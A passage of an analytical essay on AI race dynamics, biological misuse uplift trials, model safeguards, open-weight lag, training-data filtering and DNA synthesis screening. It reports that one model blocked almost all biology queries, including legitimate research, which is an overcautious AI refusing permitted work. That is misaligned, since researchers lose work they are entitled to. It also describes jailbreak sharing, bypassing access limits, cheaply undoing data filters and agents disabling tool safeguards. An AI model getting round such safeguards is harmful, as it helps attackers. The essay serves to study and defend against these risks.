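This argument assumes that waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster. If one company's restraint leads the other to hold back, the risk of disaster is no longer the same whether a company races or waits. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allow for that possibility in a model of two countries. They find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived drawbacks of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first. Tan replies that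 their model describes a choice made before the race begins. Neither model can establish whether frontier developers are still at that stage.

Gan is also pessimistic, for another reason. In Gan's model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Going faster improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, while its own speed adds only a third of the industry's hazard. Choosing separately, the labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 per cent.

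If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. For the same reason, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed.

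Gan takes the 75 per cent input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't evidence of how dangerous the race is. With an input of 25 per cent, a common rule still cuts the risk to about 4 per cent. The more important assumption is that each lab sticks to one share. Labs can't watch for cheating and then retaliate, as they can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where this makes pacing possible. Gan's result therefore applies best to a promise that nobody checks. Gan finds one way to slow the race without a rule, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings at once, so that none can get ahead. But those findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

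*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and more firms lead to more speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains why in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In this model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, so one company's example has more influence than in Gan's model.

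Competition can also delay a risky technology without any agreement. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may rush to deploy first, but may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments for free. A rush is more likely when the firms' technologies are more similar.

### Which harms would reach the companies

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms weigh a disaster only by the profits they would lose. They note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted losses to society. Biological weapons, great-power war and unemployment therefore give developers unequal motives for voluntary restraint, even where they are equally bad for everyone else.

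Suppose that racing creates an engineered-pandemic hazard of 0.15 a year. If every such pandemic would end the firms' profits, pacing is worth 5 and racing 4, as in the table, and both firms prefer to pace. If only one in three would end their profits and the others would leave them untouched, the hazard that the firms count falls to 0.05. Racing is then worth 6.67, and they race, although the danger to the public is the same.

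A pandemic could be bad enough to end a developer's business, and *Racing to Ruin* gives a deadly synthetic pathogen as one example of the disaster in its model. But a pandemic could also kill a great many people while leaving data centres running and customers at home using AI. The motive for restraint is therefore strong for the very worst pandemics and much weaker for smaller ones. In the models, the leader can remove the danger by slowing down, but it can't do that if biological misuse is a weakest-link problem.

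A war between great powers could also end developers' profits by destroying data centres or cutting off the supply of chips. A company that took this seriously would have a selfish reason to avoid provoking one. But its own models may add only a little to the risk, and governments decide whether to fight. If a government also pays well for military AI, rivalry between states makes it more profitable to develop AI quickly. Developers then have some motive for restraint, but probably a weaker one than the scale of the harm would suggest.

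Unemployment doesn't necessarily threaten developers' profits. If customers buy AI to save on wages, the workers' loss is part of why α is high. With no hazard, firms in this model race for any gain in growth, however small.

Job losses could still affect developers indirectly. People without wages buy less, which might reduce what developers earn from better models. If α − β fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and the firms would be more willing to slow down in response to some other danger. A public backlash that threatened to shut the companies down would itself count as a hazard.

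Governments can change which losses a company takes into account. Tan proposes private liability, under which a developer that deploys an unsafe system must pay for the damage. In Tan's model, a large enough liability removes the incentive to deploy at an expected loss, because the liability falls on the company that deployed first and so no longer cancels out. Tan admits that no court could collect after an existential disaster, so liability works only if the prospect of it deters the company beforehand.

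## Biological misuse: how much AI helps an attacker

Uplift is how much AI increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task, compared with the other resources available to them. If a model gives an alarming answer that the person could have found with a search engine in ten minutes, the uplift is close to zero. If the answer is wrong, the uplift may be negative.

Every safety framework that frontier developers had published by July 2025 mentions biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic concentrates on biology because a virus could spread far beyond the first target of an attack, and because cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made the materials easier to obtain. It considers an attack unlikely but worries about one because the consequences could be so severe.

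### Four measurements that people confuse

People often cite one measurement of this risk as if it were another. At least four are in use:

- a model's score on biology questions;
- how much better novices do on written or computer-based tasks when a model helps them;
- how often people succeed in a real laboratory;
- the chance that somebody carries out an attack.

Nobody has measured how much AI changes the likelihood of a biological attack. Other measurements are poor substitutes because that likelihood also depends on how many people want to attack and whether they can get a laboratory and materials. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 100 people in a decade seriously want to make a biological weapon. One in ten of them gets a laboratory and materials, and one in fifty of those has the knowledge and skill to finish. The expected number of weapons is 100 × 0.1 × 0.02, or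 0.2. If AI doubles the share who can finish, the expected number rises to 0.4, but if nobody can get the materials, it is zero however good the model is. AI could also change the other numbers, for instance by persuading more people that an attempt is worth making.

Who gets the help also matters. Novices are numerous but need help with almost everything. A trained biologist starts far closer to a working weapon, so a little help could matter more.

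How much AI helps an attacker also depends on the kind of AI. A general language model explains, plans and troubleshoots in words, which is most useful to people who lack knowledge. A specialised biological design tool, such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold, works on molecules. Its output is of little use to someone who can't interpret it or build anything from it, so the main worry is that trained teams could make something new. The two kinds are starting to merge. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes CRISPR-GPT, in which several language-model agents plan gene-editing experiments that junior researchers have carried out successfully. The trials below all tested general language models.

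### Answering questions and writing plans

The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its practical questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model in the original study answered 43.8 per cent correctly. Virologists scored 22.1 per cent on questions in their own areas of expertise.

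Both scores look low partly because a model or person must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten to get a question right. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask a colleague or a language model. The result is good evidence that models know a lot of practical virology, but it does not show that a model can guide someone through months of work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model by the company Reflection, also distinguishes such knowledge from the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. It ranks Beam among the strongest models on the test, but only on the text questions, since 172 of the 279 questions require images.

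In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices can use this knowledge. They gave 57 people eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with language models and with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each worked under only one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

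On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with models. Experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the three other tests that had an expert baseline. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues estimate that models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a little more than threefold. They describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and others repeat the figure, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer.

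That is still a large effect. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the participants were not getting the most out of them. But models did not help on a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The internet-only group scored 58 per cent and the group with models 53 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of a model's value to a novice may therefore be finding the right source.

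Tests of planning are closer to the real threat than tests of answering questions. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. One group had only the internet and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports uplift of 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for Claude Sonnet 4. These are ratios of graded scores, so they do not mean that a plan written with Opus 4 was 2.53 times as likely to work.

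A 2023 experiment with a similar design compared 15 teams and found no significant difference. Anthropic attributes the change to better models. That is plausible, but participants in the earlier experiment used models that sometimes refused to help.

AI also helps trained people, at least on written tasks. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic found a clearer effect in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. But according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, nobody in the company's trial of catastrophic scenarios wrote a plan that graders judged both greatly improved by AI and credibly executable.

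### The laboratory trial

Very few studies have tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. Anthropic ran one in 2024, with eight participants doing basic tasks, and saw no uplift. In another pilot, with ten people, the group with AI tended to do better, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

The best evidence comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its randomised trial of 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours, in how to use language models. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, then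 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

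| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Models made no significant difference to the main measure. They did seem to help with cell culture, where the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the people with models considered them less useful by the end than in the second week.

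Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the group with models to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a substantial benefit. The trial is good evidence that 2025 models did not have a very large effect on novices, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

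Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that the chance of finishing a sequence of tasks is the product of the chances of finishing each one. If three independent tasks each have a 40 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 6.4 per cent. If a model raises each chance to 50 per cent, the chance of completing all three rises to 12.5 per cent, so modest help at every step nearly doubles it. But if a model helps a great deal with two tasks and a novice still can't do the third, the chance of completing all three stays at zero.

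### Why companies added safeguards before there was proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added its AI Safety Level 3 protections, including classifiers, which are programs that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous ones. It did so because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education build a weapon, though it had not shown that the model could. OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the system's biological capability as "High" while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence that a novice could use the system to cause severe harm.

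Both companies acted because a missing filter could contribute to a pandemic, whereas an unnecessary one inconveniences some biologists. Proof also takes a long time to gather. METR (2026) reports that a large laboratory trial like Active Site's needed four people working full-time for more than a year. Active Site's trial began a month after Opus 4 was released, and newer models were available by the time its results came out the following February.

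The trial included Opus 4 with its filters switched off. It found no significant effect, so nobody has shown that the filters prevented anything. But the results are also compatible with a doubling of success on a typical task, so they do not show that the precaution was a mistake.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons and is much harder to reach, because a model would have to stand in for a world-leading expert or research team. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also finds, with some uncertainty,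 that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, falls short of CB-2.

When a developer treats a model as having a capability, it is making a decision about safeguards, not reporting a measurement. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, reports that even for Mythos 5, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to make such weapons. The judgments on CB-2 depend heavily on a small number of experts, and Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the biological risks of Mythos 5.1, although outsiders tested it for other dangers. The assessments therefore show that a well-informed company is less and less sure that its models are safe, but they are much weaker evidence of how many more people could build a weapon.

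The precautions have nevertheless become stricter. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, including much legitimate research. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Its latest framework adds lower levels that prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical one (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). OpenAI's framework has a Critical level above High, and OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach it for cybersecurity.

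### What Anthropic has seen its users do

Trials can't show whether anyone is trying to misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases from the company's own services in which its models assisted, or were asked to assist, research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic knows of no other private company that has published such evidence. The people involved were working scientists in places where the company does not offer its models, and some of their projects had state support. Their work could also have had medical uses, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

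The amount of help varied a lot. In one case, the classifiers had restricted a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company judged gave limited, mainly clerical help with analysis and planning. In another, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

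The five cases show that trained scientists working on dangerous subjects want frontier models enough to get around access restrictions, though Anthropic does not take them as evidence that Claude has brought a biological attack closer. None of the cases involves a novice planning an attack, the kind of user most trials imitate. That is only slightly reassuring, because Anthropic chose notable cases and can't see what people do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers.

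The cases also show how hard it is to judge intent from a conversation. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed their work was basic or defensive science. If a model had asked them about their purpose, they would have given honest but misleading answers. Anthropic concludes that developers need to combine filters with checks on who the user is.

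### Whether skill, materials and intent are the real barriers

Sceptics about AI's biological risks say that lack of information was never the obstacle to an attack. They argue that an attacker also needs hands-on skill, materials, equipment and a wish to kill indiscriminately, none of which a chatbot supplies.

This objection has a good deal of historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years, but its repeated attempts to attack people with biological weapons in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compares the cult with state programmes and argues that weapons work depends on expertise that a team develops together and that is difficult to transfer. If so, even an excellent written explanation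 leaves out much of what an attacker would need.

But some of Aum's failures were scientific mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught, and a capable model could be such an adviser. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at a government biodefence laboratory carried out the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, which killed five people. This supports the view that skill and access matter, since the scientist the FBI named had both. It also suggests that one expert can do what a rich organisation could not, which makes help for experts more worrying than help for non-experts.

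The laboratory evidence is mixed as well. Active Site's trial supports the objection, because very few people finished even with eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and unfiltered models. But more than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Everyone in Anthropic's small pilot also did surprisingly well with or without AI, though the tasks were basic.

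In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, reported that the failures may also be explained by the models' advice, which was often bad on a part of the task that requires no manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the DNA-assembly task using the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as having asked for the right materials. Only 29 of them used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

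This weakens the argument from hands-on skill, but by less than it first appears. The 29 who got the planning right may also have been the more able participants, so the others might not have matched their 41 per cent success rate even with correct plans. Bad advice from models also cannot explain all the failures, because the internet-only group, which had no model to mislead it, did not do significantly better. More importantly, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Progress is uneven, however. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models improving on biology questions but still struggling to design DNA constructs from start to finish.

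Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, challenge the objection more directly. "Tacit knowledge" is know-how that is hard to write down, and they argue that the term lumps together very different skills. Basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, which well over 100,000 biology graduates a year acquire in the United States alone.

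The argument depends on that claim about the simplest route, which Jia and colleagues support with their own laboratory experience rather than a trial. Active Site's participants had weeks of unsupervised practice, and about 94 per cent did not complete the core tasks. A determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about assuming that basic skills are enough.

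The trial did not test whether novices could obtain materials, which is a separate barrier. Active Site provided the equipment and reagents, and it tested each task separately instead of asking people to complete a whole project. A novice working alone would probably do worse. AI can advise on what to buy, but suppliers can still refuse to sell, and companies that make custom DNA can screen orders.

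Intent is probably the factor AI changes least. Few people want to cause a pandemic, and better models would not obviously make more people want to. Intelligence agencies are still worried. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the British security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

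The objection is weak for such states because they already have the skills, materials and intent, though AI might speed up their work or give them a new idea. It is still strong for novices, but it weakens as the models' advice improves. AI could therefore plausibly help both groups cause harm. A large laboratory trial has measured how much AI helps novices, using models from 2025, but no laboratory trial has done so for trained biologists. Such a trial would be affordable, since METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million and suggests that AI companies could pool the money for others.

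## Why one company's biological safeguards are not enough

Someone who wants help with a biological weapon doesn't have to ask the most careful company. If one model refuses, they can try a competitor's, or download an open-weight model and run it where nobody is watching. The argument for a common minimum of biological safeguards starts from there:

1. An attacker can choose among models.
2. The least protected model that is capable enough to be useful therefore sets how much help the attacker can get.
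3. A company that adds safeguards bears the cost, while the whole public shares the benefit.
4. Some companies will therefore do too little if each decides alone, so all of them need to meet a common minimum.

Attackers can usually choose which model to use, but models are not interchangeable. The scientists in Anthropic's misuse cases, for example, got around the company's access restrictions instead of settling for a model they could use freely.

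A careful company can lose customers, since the legitimate researchers whom Claude Fable 5's filters turned away could take their work to a rival. The company gets some of the benefit of its safeguards, because a pandemic traced to its model could ruin it. This is probably one reason several companies have added safeguards without any agreement. But most of the people a safeguard protects are not the company's customers.

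Even when companies make decisions separately, competition may well raise standards among those that want the same staff and customers. In the November essay, Amodei argues that competition can spread good practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. But this has little effect on a developer that hires elsewhere and gives its model away, and an attacker needs only one such developer.

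### Five models, one of them unprotected

Suppose five companies have equally capable models. Four block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and the fifth blocks none. The table shows an attacker's chance of getting help, assuming one independent attempt per model.

| Share of dangerous requests blocked | Attacker tries one model at random | Attacker tries all five |
|---|---|---|
| Four block 95%, one blocks none | 24% | 100% |
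| Four block 99%, one blocks none | 21% | 100% |
| All five block 95% | 5% | 23% |
| All five block 99% | 1% | 5% |

If the four careful companies agree to raise their standard from 95 to 99 per cent, the change makes no noticeable difference to a persistent attacker and only slightly hinders one who gives up after a single refusal. Bringing the fifth company up to 95 per cent would hinder attackers far more than any improvement at the other four.

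A common minimum also has to be high. Even if all five companies block 95 per cent of attempts, an attacker who tries each of them once has nearly a one in four chance of getting past at least one. The chance would be lower if the same requests failed at every company, and higher if the attacker learned from each refusal.

The example assumes that the unprotected model is as good as the others. If it is a year behind, the attacker gets only the help that the leading models could have given a year ago, and the four companies' safeguards block any further help the newer models could give. How much an agreement among frontier developers can achieve therefore depends on how far behind the unprotected models are.

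### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer that publishes a model's weights is in much the same position as the fifth company. Estimates of how far such models trail the frontier vary by a factor of about three. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average of four months on its index of general capability. One independent analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives 3.4 months for the best open model it covers. Another, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably a better guide to practical use, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen.

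None of these estimates is for biology. Epoch AI's separate estimate for cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026, so the gap in one field can differ from the overall gap.

Anthropic added stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If open-weight models trail by the estimated three to ten months, they reached the same general level of capability between August 2025 and March 2026. If their biological capabilities kept pace, then by March at the latest anyone could download a model that gives the help those protections withheld. Safeguards on the newest models still withhold any help those models could give beyond what open-weight models offer.

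Only 3 per cent of 375 specialised biological tools have any safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many of these tools do harmless work, so the figure overstates the danger, but frontier developers' safeguards on chatbots do not prevent misuse of the rest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents could operate specialised tools for people who lack the expertise, and may ignore or disable the tools' built-in safeguards.

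### Removing dangerous material from training data

Once someone else controls a model, they can easily strip out its refusals and filters. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The method that combined a keyword search with a classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

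The filtered models scored much lower on tests of knowledge about the hazardous topics and no worse on the other tests. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore that knowledge, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. No defence in the study survived an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

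A safeguard can make a task ten times harder and still leave it cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 in computing. The estimate assumes that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model, which would not be true of many attackers.

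Maiwald and colleagues tested what happens when viral proteins are left out of the training data for models that learn patterns in proteins. They compared models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins while hardly affecting their work on others, and the effect grew with model size. On one task, predicting what mutations do, filtered models gained only 36 per cent as much from scaling up as unfiltered models did on viral proteins, compared with 99 per cent as much on other proteins.

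Restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown this for frontier models. The tests measured how well models predict proteins, which is not a direct measure of how much harm they could do.

Removing the data is therefore worthwhile, mainly because it stops people who can't retrain a model, who are also the novices most uplift trials study. A well-organised team would get past this safeguard, and the Forum's paper on agents warns that frontier systems may help users restore what a developer filtered out.

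### What the delay is worth

Open-weight models catch up with frontier models, and the safeguards on open-weight models fail, so safeguards on frontier models delay access to a dangerous capability but don't prevent it. The delay is useful only if somebody builds defences in the meantime.

A four-month head start gives companies that screen DNA orders time to update their software, and researchers time to use the new model to look for weaknesses before attackers have it. It is not enough time to build a disease-surveillance network or a vaccine factory, or to fix the US system, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some classes of threat.

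New American rules on DNA orders take full effect in October 2027. If a protected frontier model gained a dangerous capability in December 2026 and open-weight models lagged by four months, an open-weight model would have the same capability in April 2027, six months before the rules fully apply. With a ten-month lag, it would gain the capability in the same month the rules take full effect.

### Controlling DNA instead of models

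One objection is that if someone can always find an unprotected model, society should leave the models alone and control what an attacker needs in the physical world: synthetic DNA, laboratories and time before anyone notices an outbreak. Such controls work whichever model the attacker used, if any. Open models also have benefits. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, quotes a July letter in which 235 companies argue that closed models can also be breached or misused and that open ones let a broad community find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that models could help with biological attacks, but that it had never advocated a ban on open weights.

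The usual view is that the two kinds of control complement each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls society-level measures "a complement to technical safeguards". *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) combines AI models, biological data, DNA screening, disease detection and emergency response in a single framework.

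Several barriers stop more attacks than one, but better screening also reduces what model safeguards add. Suppose, for illustration, that ten attacks would succeed if there were no barriers, that screening stops 80 per cent of attacks and that model safeguards stop half. On their own, the safeguards prevent five attacks. With screening in place, two attacks remain and the safeguards prevent one of them. If screening were cheap and nearly complete, the case for burdensome restrictions on models would therefore be much weaker.

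It is not complete yet. The risk first drew attention in 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus, and as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, recount, private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse. American screening remained voluntary for most of the time since. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy with penalties attached. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes what it requires:

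- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
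- Violators can lose their funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that careful suppliers have had to compete against those that skip it. The safety of DNA synthesis therefore also depends on the least careful suppliers.

Experts generally welcomed the policy but found other gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who expects the policy to make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. She adds that screening is only one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that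 NIST has the funds to do its part in time.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole American market. Opponents object that any list of dangerous sequences is subjective and that compliance could burden small companies (Quartz, 2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to American customers. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the world meets that target, nearly one provider in five might not screen both.

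AI companies have already acted together on synthesis screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make it mandatory, reproduced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Signing was easy for them because the direct costs would fall on another industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) remarks that their own technology helped to create the threat. But leading American DNA manufacturers also signed, and a law can bind careless suppliers that an agreement among careful suppliers would not cover.

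### Which joint measures the argument supports

The case for shared tests is strongest, because without them nobody knows which company has the weakest safeguards. There is no agreed way to judge biological safeguards, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark model refuses 98 per cent of bioweapons requests. That figure is hard to compare with a rival's unless both companies used the same requests, and it does not measure how often the model refuses harmless biology requests. GovAI recommends common benchmarks that report both kinds of error, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs once they are bypassed. It also recommends that companies report separately on each major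 way they offer a model, since a model's safeguards may be weaker on some platforms than on others.

The argument supports a minimum standard for safeguards, provided that it covers the least careful developer with a capable model. If only the four careful companies in the example adopt the standard, they take on the burden while a persistent attacker can still use a less careful developer's model. They might still adopt it as a template for legislation, and it would slow down attackers who need the best model available. For open-weight models, a useful minimum would be to try to undo the model's safeguards and then test it for dangerous biological capabilities before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish it.

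Threat reporting is the measure that works best when only some companies take part. After one company bans someone for suspicious biology requests, that person can open an account with another the same day. If companies warn each other about such users, each new member makes it harder for them to switch. Companies can also share newly discovered ways around safeguards so that others can block them.

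The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has done the most here. By March 2025, all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 confirms that members have used the agreement, including to exchange collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The Forum has also used it to develop guidance and test datasets on dual-use biology questions, and plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much misuse this has prevented.

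The Frontier Model Forum's other biological work mostly develops common vocabulary and methods. Its *Publications* include a classification of biological safety tests (December 2024), proposals on how much of the results to report to different audiences (March 2025), a paper on capability thresholds (May 2025) and one on testing for dangerous knowledge in several languages (July 2026). These make it easier to agree on shared tests, but they do not oblige members to meet any particular standard.

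Companies can more easily accept a strict minimum standard if vetted scientists still have access to a model's full biological abilities, because they can then block everyone else more firmly and lose fewer customers. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a test of how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, suggests leaving the most hazardous agent capabilities out of widely available models and giving them to accredited researchers. GovAI adds that a company should oversee use more closely wherever it relaxes the model's restrictions. Companies would need common vetting criteria, because otherwise an applicant rejected by one company will try the most lenient one.

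Biological risk gives the least support to general pacing. Pacing would slow progress on all of a model's capabilities to restrain a small part of them, and it would do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. It might not even delay the danger. Suppose frontier developers would reach some hazardous capability in January and open-weight developers in May. If only the frontier developers slow down, and they get there in April, the open-weight version still arrives in May and defenders have one month to prepare instead of four. Pacing would delay the open-weight version only if its developers joined in or if they depend on the leaders, for example through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

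A narrower commitment would fit the biological risk better. Developers could agree in advance that if a model can help create new biological weapons, they will not release it until its safeguards have passed a shared test, and will not publish its weights unless those safeguards survive tampering.

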